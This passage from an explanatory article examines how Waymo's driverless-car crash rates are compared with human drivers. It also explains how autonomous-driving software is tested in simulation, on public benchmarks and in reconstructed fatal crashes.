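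Human drivers also fail to report many crashes, while federal rules require Waymo to report even minor injuries. The federal road-safety agency estimates that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for airbag or serious-injury crashes, so its results probably slightly understate the reductions in those.

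Finally, the researchers weight the human rate by location. If Waymo drives half its miles in a dense district where people crash often, that district counts for half the benchmark. They can't do the same for the time of day, because the traffic data only gives annual averages.

Waymo's count leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes one from October 2025. A routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway it was not qualified to use, and it stopped in the right lane just past an entrance ramp. An SUV steering around it hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Police records of human crashes also omit untouched vehicles, so both counts follow the same rule. But if driverless cars stop in awkward places more often than people do, comparing the two counts will miss some of the harm.

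### Fatal crashes

Waymo does not compare deaths separately because it says it has too few miles for a significant result. News reports describe two fatal crashes involving its cars in its five cities by June 2026. In January 2025, a speeding SUV hit vehicles stopped at a red light in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed one person, according to Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, near Phoenix, ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian. Another vehicle then struck the rider and drove away, according to Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona* (2025).

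A third death, in Dallas in August 2026, falls outside the dates and cities of Waymo's data. *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that a vehicle struck a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a Waymo. By these accounts, no Waymo started any of the three collisions. Analysts still can't leave them out, because the figures for human drivers also include those hit by someone else.

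Critics have used the first two deaths against Waymo. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reports a calculation by Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, who divides the 127 million miles that Waymo had then driven by two. The result, one fatal crash per 64 million miles, is worse than the American average of about one death per 80 million. By June 2026 the same calculation gave one per 136 million. Two events are too few to establish much, since Waymo's apparent record went from worse than average to much better in nine months without any new fatal crash in those cities. The comparison is also unfair to Waymo because the San Francisco pileup involved six cars. National statistics would spread that death over the miles of all six, but Raifman's calculation assigns it entirely to Waymo.

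The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, provides a better benchmark. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) counted 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles on surface streets in Waymo's first four metropolitan areas. That is 2.2 per 100 million miles, or about six over the distance Waymo had driven by June. A fleet no safer than those drivers would have had two or fewer fatal crashes about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

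The death counts therefore favor Waymo but are not conclusive, especially because this benchmark excludes Atlanta and isn't weighted by neighborhood. Koopman told Zipper that a clear comparison would need around 2 billion miles. Waymo's total rose from 170.7 million to 271.3 million in the first half of 2026, or about 17 million miles a month. At that pace, Waymo would need more than eight more years to reach 2 billion, though a growing fleet would get there sooner.

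### Independent checks

Henry Liu, who directs a transportation research center at the University of Michigan, complained to Zipper that nobody had published an unbiased, transparent analysis, and that Waymo chooses what to release. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replied that the data is public and outsiders are free to analyze it.

The IIHS researchers have since done so. They took every federal report of a crash involving a Level 4 vehicle from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed duplicates, incidents on private property and cases in which the automation was off. They then read the remaining 736 crash descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Two of the three researchers had to agree, and they counted every "maybe" as a yes. They judged 22% of the crashes reportable, including 64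 that involved driverless Waymos over about 50 million miles. Waymo's crash rate was 68% below that of human drivers, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. For injury crashes, the reduction was 81%, very close to Waymo's own figure.

The agreement is reassuring because the IIHS, unlike Waymo, made no assumption about how many human crashes go unreported. But both analyses rely on Waymo's mileage figures and, for the most part, its crash descriptions. Their estimates of the human crash rate also differ widely. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS found 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes accounts for part of this gap. Most of the rest probably comes from geography, because the IIHS averaged over the whole urban area and Waymo gave more weight to the busy streets its cars use. Waymo does better than human drivers in San Francisco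 by either benchmark, with an advantage of 90% by its own and 76% by the IIHS's.

In the IIHS study, Waymo's overall crash rate relative to human drivers varied more by city. It was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, though that figure is based on two crashes.

One objection is that about half of the Waymos in the IIHS crashes had nobody inside. This must lower the injury count somewhat. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that its airbag crashes are down by as much as its injury crashes.

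Another objection is that the average driver is too low a bar, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues accept that beating this average does not by itself make a car "safe". The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, made a stricter comparison using claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer bodily-injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have better safety equipment than average.

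A comparison with professional drivers would also be useful, but Waymo says nobody publishes suitable crash and mileage data for them. A group called Impact NYC nevertheless concluded that Waymo has more crashes causing serious injury or death than New York's for-hire fleet. Miller, who writes the newsletter Changing Lanes, rejects that finding. Waymo's published rate is about 1.1 such crashes per 100 million miles, roughly the national rate for deaths alone. A large fleet of human drivers is unlikely to do much better than that, and it is more likely that the two sets of figures define a serious injury differently.

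### New software

These statistics all describe past driving. Bryan Reimer, the MIT researcher, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so the cars on the road today may differ from those that built the record. Koopman likewise warned Zipper that a bad update could turn the car into a "death machine" next Tuesday.

An average over 271 million miles would barely change after such an event. Suppose an update made Waymo's cars ten times as likely to be in an injury crash, and the company needed a week to withdraw it. The fleet would drive about 4 million miles in that week and have roughly 27 injury crashes instead of three. Yet Waymo's overall advantage over human drivers would fall only from 82% to 80%.

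Waymo answers that researchers routinely pool different versions of a safety technology. Studies of automatic emergency braking, for example, combine several manufacturers' systems. It adds that most of its miles are recent, and that splitting the data would leave too few crashes in each part. Pooling is a reasonable way to measure how Waymo's service has affected road safety so far. But applying the result to a new release requires assuming that the release is at least as safe as earlier ones, and Waymo relies on separate testing before release to establish that.

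Koopman wants companies to "reset the odometer" after major updates, counting miles from zero again. Waymo could do this for more common outcomes, such as serious-injury crashes. Its benchmark for human drivers is 0.21 of these crashes per million miles, so by the failure-free formula a new release would need about 14 million miles without one to show a lower rate. The fleet covers that distance in less than a month. For fatal crashes, at the IIHS rate, the release would need about 136 million miles without one, which would take eight months. Newer software would probably have replaced it by then.

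### New cities and roads

A good safety record in one place is also uncertain evidence of safety in another. Waymo operates in 15 cities but publishes comparisons for five, and Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not hold in places where Waymo has yet to launch. Those results apply even less to other companies. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate other companies' crash rates.

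Road type matters as well. Liu told Zipper that Waymo had driven mostly on urban streets with limits of 35 mph or less. Leaving freeways out of the human benchmark addresses part of this objection, but it doesn't account for the difference between quiet streets and fast suburban roads. In the IIHS sample, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes.

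A strong safety record on other roads can fail to carry over to freeways. California's November 2026 ban came a year after Waymo began offering freeway rides there, and regulators had already restricted those rides in May. Waymo told Sataua that the incidents behind the ban caused no injuries or collisions, so they would not appear in its crash statistics even if those statistics covered freeways.

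### Learning by deploying

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) points out that road testing also exposes people to the failures engineers are looking for. By RAND's figures, if a car kills 20% less often than human drivers, the 11 billion miles needed to prove it would involve about 99 deaths. A car worse than human drivers would kill more people over that distance. Safety drivers reduce the danger, but their presence makes the tests weaker evidence of how the car would perform without them.

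Delaying the release of driverless cars can also cause harm. Waymo cites a later RAND model in which releasing cars slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. But that argument applies only if the car is already safer than a human driver, and a company has no driverless miles to show this before it removes the driver. It needs other evidence to justify the first driverless mile, and much of that comes from simulation.

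## What happens in a simulated test drive?

In a simulated test drive, real driving software controls a virtual car. The simulator calculates what the car's sensors would detect, passes this to the software, moves the car as the software directs, and repeats the cycle many times a second. Engineers call the car under test the ego vehicle, to distinguish it from other road users.

### One step of the simulation

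AlpaSim, an open-source simulator from the chipmaker NVIDIA, has a central program that keeps track of the scene and advances the simulated time. According to NVIDIA, this program uses separate services for the driving software, camera images, traffic, controls and physics.

In the earlier example, a woman steps out from behind a van 25 meters ahead of a car traveling at 13.9 meters per second. Each step of the simulation begins with the *scene state*, which consists of the position, heading and speed of the car, the van and the woman, along with a map of the road. The renderer places virtual cameras at the car's current position and produces the images they would record. The driving software receives these images and plans the next few seconds, in this case hard braking.

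A controller converts the plan into steering and brake commands, and a model of the *vehicle dynamics* calculates how the car responds. If each step lasts 0.1 seconds, braking at 7 meters per second squared lowers the speed to 13.2 meters per second while the car travels 1.36 meters. In the same step, the traffic service moves the woman 0.14 meters at walking pace. Scoring software checks whether the car has hit anything or left the road, and the next step starts from the new positions. The car needs about 20 steps to stop.

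Many simulators use a simple vehicle model, the kinematic bicycle model, which replaces each pair of wheels with a single wheel and assumes that the tires never slip. The car's heading then changes at a rate of v × tan(δ) / L, where v is the speed, δ the steering angle and L the distance between the axles. At 10 meters per second, with the wheels turned 5 degrees and the axles 2.8 meters apart, the car turns about 18 degrees per second. The model works well for ordinary driving but cannot reproduce a skid on ice.

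The controller can also cause failures that have little to do with the driving software's decisions. *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adapted openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, to drive in AlpaSim. When openpilot's plans went straight to the simulator's controller, the car spun in 32 of 433 test scenes. Some plans required harder braking than the brakes could deliver, and the controller steered instead because steering carried no penalty.

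The simulator also needs to account for delays, since a real car takes time to process an image and build up brake pressure. If the simulator leaves out 0.2 seconds of delay, a virtual car at 50 km/h will stop 2.8 meters before the real one would. AlpaSim therefore lets engineers add artificial delays.

### Why the loop has to be closed

This kind of test is closed-loop, because the software's choices change what it sees next. In open-loop testing, the software receives recorded images in a fixed order whatever it chooses, and engineers compare its plans with what the human driver did.

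Suppose the software steers 1 degree too far to the right. In an open-loop test, the next image still comes from the path the human drove, so each plan looks nearly correct. In a closed-loop test at 15 meters per second, the car drifts 0.26 meters every second and is a meter off course after four seconds. Its cameras now show a view that is rare in the training data, because human drivers seldom wander out of their lanes. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identifies this build-up of small errors as a main reason that imitating recorded drivers isn't enough.

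Open-loop tests can also reward software for copying the car's current speed, which predicts its future speed quite well because most recorded driving is steady. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) explains that a system that learns to do this brakes too late when the car ahead slows down. To prevent this, the research group withholds the car's speed during the first stage of training, so that the network has to learn to interpret the images before it can use the speed.

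### Log replay

The easiest way to fill a simulated road with realistic traffic is to reuse a recording of a real drive. In this method, called log replay, the ego vehicle can drive differently from the recording, but all other road users repeat their recorded movements exactly.

Suppose the ego vehicle in the recording drove at 15 meters per second, with another car 20 meters behind it at the same speed. In the simulation, new software detects a ball near the curb and slows the ego vehicle to 10 meters per second. The replayed car keeps going at 15, because nothing made it slow down in the recording. It closes the gap at 5 meters per second and hits the ego vehicle after four seconds. A real driver would almost certainly have braked, so the simulated crash may not indicate a fault in the software.

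Scoring rules often deal with this by counting only collisions that are the ego vehicle's fault, which usually excludes being hit from behind. But the software can then brake for no reason without being penalized, although that might cause a crash on a real road.

Log replay can also make a test too easy. If a recorded driver slowed to let the ego vehicle merge, the replayed car will slow again even if the new software makes the ego vehicle cut in without signaling. The simulation doesn't show how that driver would have responded to the new behavior.

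Gao and colleagues encountered the problem when they tried to improve their system's timing. They made the car stop exactly where the human driver had and wait for the same length of time, but this produced no measurable gain. The scoring ignored traffic lights, and when the car stopped correctly but set off late, a replayed car ran into it. Setting off early was also risky. In 31 of the 35 front-end collisions for which the human's timing was known, the software was ahead of the human driver, typically by two seconds.

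Log replay is most reliable while the car being tested stays close to its recorded motion. For example, it is better suited to checking that updated software still detects a cyclist than to testing how the car merges.

### Traffic that reacts

Rule-based traffic is the simplest alternative. A common choice is the Intelligent Driver Model, which sets a car's acceleration from its own speed and its distance from the car ahead:

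acceleration = a × [1 − (v / v₀)⁴ − (s* / s)²]

s* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its driver's preferred speed, s the gap to the car ahead and Δv the speed at which that gap is closing. The desired gap, s*, grows with both v and Δv. The remaining values are the driver's maximum acceleration a, comfortable braking b, preferred time gap T and minimum distance s₀.

The following car in the log-replay example might have a desired speed of 15 meters per second, a minimum distance of 2 meters, a time gap of 1 second, and values of 1.5 and 2 meters per second squared for a and b. Once the ego vehicle has slowed to 10 meters per second, the following car's desired gap is about 39 meters, but the actual gap is 20 meters. The formula therefore makes the following car brake at 5.6 meters per second squared, which prevents the false crash.

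However, such drivers are unrealistically attentive. If the ego vehicle cuts in only 5 meters ahead at the same two speeds, the formula requires the other car to brake at about 90 meters per second squared, more than ten times what its tires allow. Unless engineers cap the braking, a reckless maneuver will look safe. The rules also cover only part of the traffic. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which vehicles react but pedestrians replay their recorded movements.

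Learned agents are neural networks trained on recorded traffic. At each step, a network estimates the probability of each movement that each road user could make next, and the simulator picks one per road user at random according to those probabilities. In the same scene, a driver may therefore yield in one run and accelerate in the next. NVIDIA has said it will add a learned traffic model, CAT-K, to AlpaSim.

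These agents can react differently from the road users in a recording and still be realistic, so Waymo's Sim Agents challenge, which began in 2023, asks each model for 32 versions of the next eight seconds of a recorded scene. The scoring software measures speeds, accelerations, distances between road users and positions relative to the road edge in all 32, then calculates how likely the model was to produce what really happened. Suppose a recorded car slowed to 5 meters per second at a junction. A model that slows it to about that speed in 20 of its 32 versions scores well on speed, while a model that always sends it through at 12 meters per second scores badly.

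This method gives higher scores to agents that show a realistic range of behavior, but it compares them with what people did in the recordings. It is therefore weaker evidence of how the agents would react when the driverless car does something human drivers rarely do, such as stopping in a lane of moving traffic.

### Drawing the scene with a game engine

CARLA, an open-source simulator widely used in research, produces camera images with a video-game engine. Artists build the streets, cars and people as 3D models, and the engine calculates how they look from any position. CARLA can also simulate lidar by tracing each laser beam to the first surface it hits. Engineers can move a parked car, change the weather or place a child behind a van, and they know exactly where everything is.

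The drawback is the work needed to make the scenes look real. *Para-Lane* (Ni, Du and colleagues, 2025) notes that detailed models and materials are expensive to create, and that sensor noise and the movement of fog and water remain difficult to imitate. Cao and colleagues add that building scenes by hand limits their variety. A network trained on real streets may fail in CARLA because the images look unfamiliar, or succeed because the simulated streets are tidier than real ones.

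### Reconstructing a recorded scene

Neural reconstruction starts with a recording instead. The usual method, Gaussian splatting, represents a street as a very large number of soft, semi-transparent blobs, each with a position, size, shape and color. A computer adjusts the blobs until images rendered from them match the recorded images. It can then render the street from new camera positions. Moving cars need their own blobs so the simulator can move them separately from the background.

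AlpaSim works this way and came with about 900 reconstructed scenes, each 20 seconds long. The blobs work well for producing images but poorly for deciding whether two objects have touched. *OpenLongTail* (2026) explains that AlpaSim therefore keeps a separate model of the ground and a map, which it uses to check for collisions and for driving off the road.

The images get worse as the ego vehicle leaves the recorded path. The recording has no data on surfaces that were hidden from the cameras, such as the far side of a parked van. Even for visible surfaces, a blob placed at the wrong distance can look right from the original position but wrong from a meter to the side. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) lists the resulting defects as blur, ghost images, missing areas and shapes floating in the air.

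Ni and colleagues measured the loss by driving the same streets three times, once in each of three parallel lanes. They reconstructed 25 scenes from one lane and compared the rendered images with real photographs using the peak signal-to-noise ratio. A higher ratio means a closer match, and a drop of 3 decibels means roughly twice the squared error.

| Where the test photographs came from | Match, in decibels |
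|---|---|
| The recorded lane | 22.99 |
| One lane over | 17.05 |
| Two lanes over | 16.26 |
| A lane between two recorded lanes | 18.74 |

Moving over by one lane roughly quadruples the squared error. Recording the lanes on both sides helps, but recovers less than a third of the loss. These figures overstate the effect because the light changed slightly between drives. However, the researchers also removed moving vehicles and pedestrians, which are harder to reconstruct than buildings, and this makes the effect look smaller. Pixel errors also don't directly show whether driving software would misread the scene.

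Better reconstruction methods help mainly with small camera shifts. *DriveSplat* (2025) reports that its method beat competing methods when the camera moved 1 or 2 meters sideways, but at 5 meters they all performed about equally. Engineers can also clean up the images with a generative world model, an AI model that produces driving scenes, but some of the detail it adds will be invented.

Reconstruction is therefore more convincing for changes of speed than for changes of path. If the ego vehicle brakes earlier than the human driver did, its cameras still pass through positions that the recording covers. But if it swerves into the next lane to avoid a pedestrian, its cameras leave those positions, and the images are worst when the software most depends on them.

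### Leaving out the sensors

Some tests need no images. Engineers bypass perception and give a modular system's planner its list of objects directly. This takes much less computing and makes failures easier to explain. If the car pulls out in front of a truck that was on the list, the fault is in the planner.

Object lists are suitable for testing what the car should do once it knows what is around it, such as how large a gap it needs to turn left. They are unsuitable for testing end-to-end networks or any failure that begins with the sensors. A planner given perfect information about the woman behind the van will brake in time in every run, even if the car's cameras would have missed her.

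Engineers can reduce this problem by adding errors to the list. They might report the woman 0.3 seconds late, put her half a meter from her true position or leave her off the list for a few steps. These errors have to resemble those of the real perception system, so engineers still need sensor tests to measure how large and frequent the real errors are.

### Adding real hardware

The tests described so far are software-in-the-loop tests, in which the driving software is real and everything else is simulated. Engineers can then replace parts of the simulation with real equipment. Lambertenghi and colleagues also describe an earlier stage, model-in-the-loop, in which even the driving logic is a computational model.

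| Test | What is real | What is still simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Software-in-the-loop | The driving software | The onboard computer, sensors, car, road and traffic |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | The software and some equipment, usually the onboard computer | The car's motion, the road, the traffic and usually the sensor data |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | The software and a complete car | Some or all of the surroundings and traffic |

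Hardware-in-the-loop testing is good at exposing timing problems. Suppose the software takes 0.08 seconds to process an image on a data-center server but 0.14 seconds on the car's own computer. At 50 km/h, the extra delay means the car travels 0.83 meters farther before it starts to respond. These tests can also show what happens if the computer overheats or a cable fails.

In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a real car might drive on an empty track while a computer adds a virtual pedestrian to its sensor data. The brakes and tires are real, so the computer doesn't need to model how the car stops, and nobody is in danger if the car fails to stop. But the test needs a track and a car, and it can't run faster than real time. Software-in-the-loop tests can run on thousands of servers at once, so they suit large numbers of scenarios.

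These names don't fully describe a test. One hardware-in-the-loop rig may send realistic camera images to the onboard computer, while another sends it a list of objects. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore describe a test by stating whether each of six components is real or simulated: the road and conditions, the other road users, perception, the car's estimate of its own position, its physical response, and the computer with its driving software.

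### What the public benchmarks simulate

Companies rarely publish details of their own simulators, but researchers compare driving software on public benchmarks. Three of the best known are NAVSIM, Bench2Drive and the AlpaSim challenge.

| Benchmark | Images | Do the software's choices affect later images? | Other road users |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM v1 | Recorded | No | Replayed |
| NAVSIM v2, two-stage version | Recorded, then reconstructed | Partly | Vehicles follow rules, pedestrians are replayed |
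| Bench2Drive | Game engine (CARLA) | Yes | Follow rules and scripts |
| AlpaSim challenge, main track | Reconstructed | Yes | Replayed |

**NAVSIM** shows the software a real recorded moment and asks for a plan covering the next four seconds. The simulator then moves the car along that plan without giving the software another look. *SimWAM*, a 2026 paper on a driving model, gives the scoring formula for the first version:

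score = NC × DAC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 C) / 12

NC is 1 if the car causes no collision, and DAC is 1 if it stays on the drivable area. If either is 0, the whole score is 0. The rest of the score is a weighted average of progress (EP), keeping a safe time to collision (TTC) and comfort (C), and the benchmark multiplies the result by 100.

The best software now scores almost as well as people. *CodeWAM* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 93.6 for its planner, and *TerraTransfer++* (2026) reports 94.8 for the recorded human drivers. The humans had perfect marks for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and time to collision, and nearly all the points they lost were for progress. The benchmark therefore leaves little room to distinguish good planners from one another.

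The second version adds checks for traffic lights, driving direction and lane keeping. Chen and colleagues' planner scored 92.1 on this version's large set of ordinary scenes, above the 90.3 that *SimWAM* (2026) lists for human drivers. The higher score doesn't show that the planner is safer than a person, since the humans again lost points mainly on progress and comfort.

A harder, two-stage test partly closes the loop. Cao and colleagues reconstructed each scene in advance and rendered it from positions up to 2 meters to either side of where the human driver ended up after four seconds. The software makes one plan from the real images and further plans from the rendered ones. The test gives most weight to the further plans that start nearest to where the first plan would have taken the car, then multiplies the scores from the two stages.

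This test has 244 real scenes and 4,164 rendered ones, according to *SimScale* (2025). Chen and colleagues' planner scored only 50.6 on it. The score dropped partly because the scores from the two stages are multiplied, so a planner that averages 71 in each stage ends up with about 50, but the scenes are also harder. OpenDriveLab reports that the winner of a 2025 NAVSIM v2 challenge scored 53.1.

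**Bench2Drive** has 220 short routes in CARLA, covering 44 types of situation, such as a cut-in or a blocked lane. A car's success rate is the share of routes it completes in time without a traffic violation. Its driving score for a route is the percentage completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each violation. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of driving models that reason before they act, reports success rates from about 40% to 58%. Other kinds of model may do better.

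CARLA's driving score can favor the wrong behavior. Suppose a lane is completely blocked 40% of the way along a route, and hitting a parked car multiplies the score by 0.6. A car that stops there gets 40 points, while one that scrapes past and finishes gets 60. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) found that when two parked cars closed off a corridor, a system that pushed through averaged 52.2, while those that stopped averaged between 37.8 and 40.6.

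Bench2Drive's comfort score had a different fault. It tended to be higher for models that spent more time standing still. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of 0.97 between the two across eight models. When they measured comfort over distance traveled instead, the correlation fell to 0.06.

**The AlpaSim challenge** ran in 2026, and its main track used scenes from nine countries. A run scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays at least 4 meters from its route. Otherwise, the score depends on how far the car gets compared with the human driver, and 80% of the human's distance earns full marks. NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026) records that the organizers had to rescore all existing entries in October because the software had wrongly failed some cars for leaving their route.

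Gao and colleagues' system came third on the main track. On their own set of 433 scenes, openpilot scored 0.377 out of 1 before they retrained it and 0.907 afterward. The second score is probably a little too high, because they had used the same scenes to choose their design. Much of the result came from a simple rule for keeping a safe distance from the car ahead. Without it, the number of scenes with front-end collisions rose from 15 to 76.

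Four planners that had never trained in AlpaSim each failed at least half of the scenes. One of them, DrivoR, scores 93.7 on NAVSIM v1 but scored only 0.349 in AlpaSim. Gao and colleagues caution that such results reflect unfamiliar images as well as poor driving.

HUGSIM, another simulator built from recorded scenes, pairs reconstructed images with traffic that responds to the car being tested, according to *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026). HUGSIM's score combines route completion with safety and comfort at each step. The three leading systems in Gao and colleagues' comparison, including their own, all scored about 0.46 out of 1.

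## Where do the test scenarios come from?

Public benchmarks such as Bench2Drive have a few hundred scenarios that researchers chose. A company that wants to remove the driver needs far more, and has to choose them itself. If its engineers leave out a dangerous situation, even a perfect simulator will not show how the car handles it.

### From a sentence to a single run

Engineers describe scenarios at three levels of detail, which Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018) defined in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*. A functional scenario is a description in words. A logical scenario turns the words into parameters, each with a range of values. A concrete scenario gives every parameter a single value. Here is a cut-in at each level, with illustrative numbers:

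| Level | The cut-in |
|---|---|
| Functional | On a straight, dry motorway, a car moves from the next lane into the ego vehicle's lane, just ahead of it |
| Logical | Ego vehicle's speed: 20 to 35 m/s. Gap: 5 to 60 m. Other car's speed: 60% to 110% of the ego vehicle's. Other car's sideways speed: 0.5 to 2 m/s. Its braking afterward: 0 to 5 m/s² |
| Concrete | Ego vehicle's speed: 30 m/s. Gap: 20 m. Other car's speed: 80% (24 m/s). Sideways speed: 1 m/s. No braking afterward |

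Safety experts can discuss a scenario described in a sentence, but a simulator can run only the concrete scenario in the last row. A logical scenario may also include how likely each value is and how the values depend on one another. For example, drivers may leave longer gaps at higher speeds. To turn a concrete scenario into a test, engineers must add what they expect the car to do.

In the concrete run, the ego vehicle is closing on the other car at 6 meters per second. If it starts braking after half a second, at 3 meters per second squared, the gap shrinks by 9 meters before the speeds match, leaving 11 meters. With a gap of 5 meters and the same delay, it would have to brake at 9 meters per second squared, which is harder than most cars can. The same sentence therefore covers both easy tests and tests that most cars could not pass by braking.

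The choice of parameters also affects the result. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) describes a cut-in using only the gap, the ego vehicle's speed and the ratio of the two speeds. It leaves out the sideways speed, although a car drifting across at 0.5 meters per second gives twice as much warning as one moving at 1 meter per second.

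The term "concrete scenario" has two meanings, according to *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025). A concrete scenario can specify the complete path of every road user, or only a set of values like those in the table. In the second case, the simulator must work out the exact paths, so two simulators may test slightly different cut-ins.

### Too many combinations

Testing ten values for each of the five parameters takes 100,000 (10⁵) runs. If each run covers 20 seconds, that is 23 days of simulated driving, which a company with many servers can do quickly. Adding the road's curvature and slope, the rain, the angle of the sun and the type of vehicle brings the total to ten parameters and 10 billion runs, or about 6,300 years of driving, for a single maneuver.

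Engineers can reduce the number of runs by grouping values that should have the same effect, testing the ends of each range, or choosing combinations carefully. About 120 runs are enough to include every pair of values for ten parameters, but they may miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine, such as a short gap, a wet road and a low sun.

Engineers also use their knowledge of the road to choose which details of a scenario to vary. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, give the example of a car pulling out of a driveway. If the driverless car is in the nearest lane, it probably makes no difference whether the road has two lanes in that direction or five. But a parked vehicle that hides the driveway does matter, so Waymo's engineers vary that instead.

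### Lists from experts and regulators

The simplest source of scenarios is a list written by experts. United Nations Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, includes guidance on critical traffic scenarios, such as another vehicle cutting in. European Union rules for fully automated vehicles also set parameters for the traffic scenarios that manufacturers and authorities use.

A list of test scenarios needs limits because no driver could avoid a collision in some cut-ins. Regulators concentrate on collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. *A Quantitative Method* estimates what is foreseeable by fitting a probability distribution to parameter values from recorded traffic. Regulation 157 uses models of a competent and careful human driver to determine what is preventable. One of these models relies on thresholds such as the time left before a collision. If the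 model reacts slowly, more crashes count as unpreventable. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) questions how competent and careful these models are.

With a shared list, regulators can give every company the same test. Companies can also pool scenarios in databases such as Safety Pool, which the University of Warwick helps to run, and exchange them in standard file formats. OpenDRIVE describes the road, and OpenSCENARIO describes what happens on it. But much of this work began with motorways, where traffic moves in one direction and pedestrians are rare. Kusano and colleagues argue that dense cities are much harder to cover because they allow many more maneuvers and interactions.

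### Events from recorded driving

Recordings of real traffic contain realistic speeds and gaps, and situations that experts might not think of. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021), for example, extracts concrete scenarios for Regulation 157 from recordings of motorway traffic. Software can find cut-ins by searching for cars that cross a lane marking close ahead of another car, and then read the parameters from the recording.

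Scenarios also come from a company's own test drives, when a safety driver takes over and engineers have to estimate whether the car would have crashed otherwise. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains how Waymo does this. The simulator starts from the car's position and speed just before the takeover, gives the driving software the recorded sensor data and calculates where the car would have gone. It then checks whether that path overlaps with the recorded path of another road user. If that road user would probably have reacted, engineers have to model the reaction too.

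Waymo counted 18 collisions and minor contacts on the road over 6.1 million miles in 2019, and this method added 29 that happened only in simulation, bringing the total to 47. Those 29 depend on assumptions about what people would have done.

Waymo also runs new software on large amounts of logged driving, whether or not anyone took over. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) calls these runs simulated deployments. They can expose faults that a new release introduces into ordinary driving. The logs contain few severe crashes, though, because even a large fleet rarely encounters one.

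### Reconstructed fatal crashes

Police files contain records of severe crashes. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) used these records to test how Waymo's software would have driven in place of the people involved. The study started with all 107 fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, a Phoenix suburb where Waymo operates.

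They obtained records for 92 of the crashes and dropped one because the road had changed. The other 91 crashes involved 166 road users in the first collision. Waymo's car could not take the place of 56 of these, mostly motorcyclists and pedestrians, and its maps or its 45 mph limit ruled out another 19. That left 91 drivers in 72 crashes for the car to replace.

The researchers divided these drivers into 52 initiators and 39 responders. An initiator makes the first surprising move, such as running a red light, and a responder has to react to it. The labels do not indicate legal fault.

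An outside engineering firm reconstructed each crash from police reports, photographs, witness statements and, where available, the vehicles' data recorders. The firm did not know that the client was Waymo or what the reconstructions were for. The researchers then replaced one driver at a time with the software that Waymo was preparing for its service in February 2021.

Timing was the difficult part because Waymo's car would obey the speed limit. If the original driver had been going 20 mph over it, Waymo's car would reach the junction later and miss the other vehicle by luck. The researchers adjusted the car's starting point so that the two would still collide if neither reacted. They also started the car far enough back that its sensors could not yet detect the other road user, who never braked or swerved to avoid it in the simulation. They ran each simulation five times and kept the worst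 result.

| Driver replaced | Simulations | Collision avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

The perfect score for initiators is evidence only that the car would not repeat the human mistakes that started these crashes. People ran red lights, drifted out of their lanes or turned without a safe gap, and Waymo designs its software not to do such things. A driverless car can also make mistakes of its own, which records of human crashes don't contain.

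The responder cases are a better test because someone else creates the danger. As the responder, Waymo's car avoided all ten collisions with pedestrians and all three with cyclists. It needed no emergency braking or swerving in 20 of the 32 cases where it avoided a collision, often because it slowed down early.

In the four less severe collisions, another vehicle turned left across the car's path at the last moment. In the best of these results, the impact speed fell from 39 to 13 mph and the estimated risk of serious injury fell from 11% to 0.7%. In the weakest, the speed fell only from 43 to 35 mph and the risk from 48% to 37%. In the three unchanged cases, another vehicle hit the car from behind.

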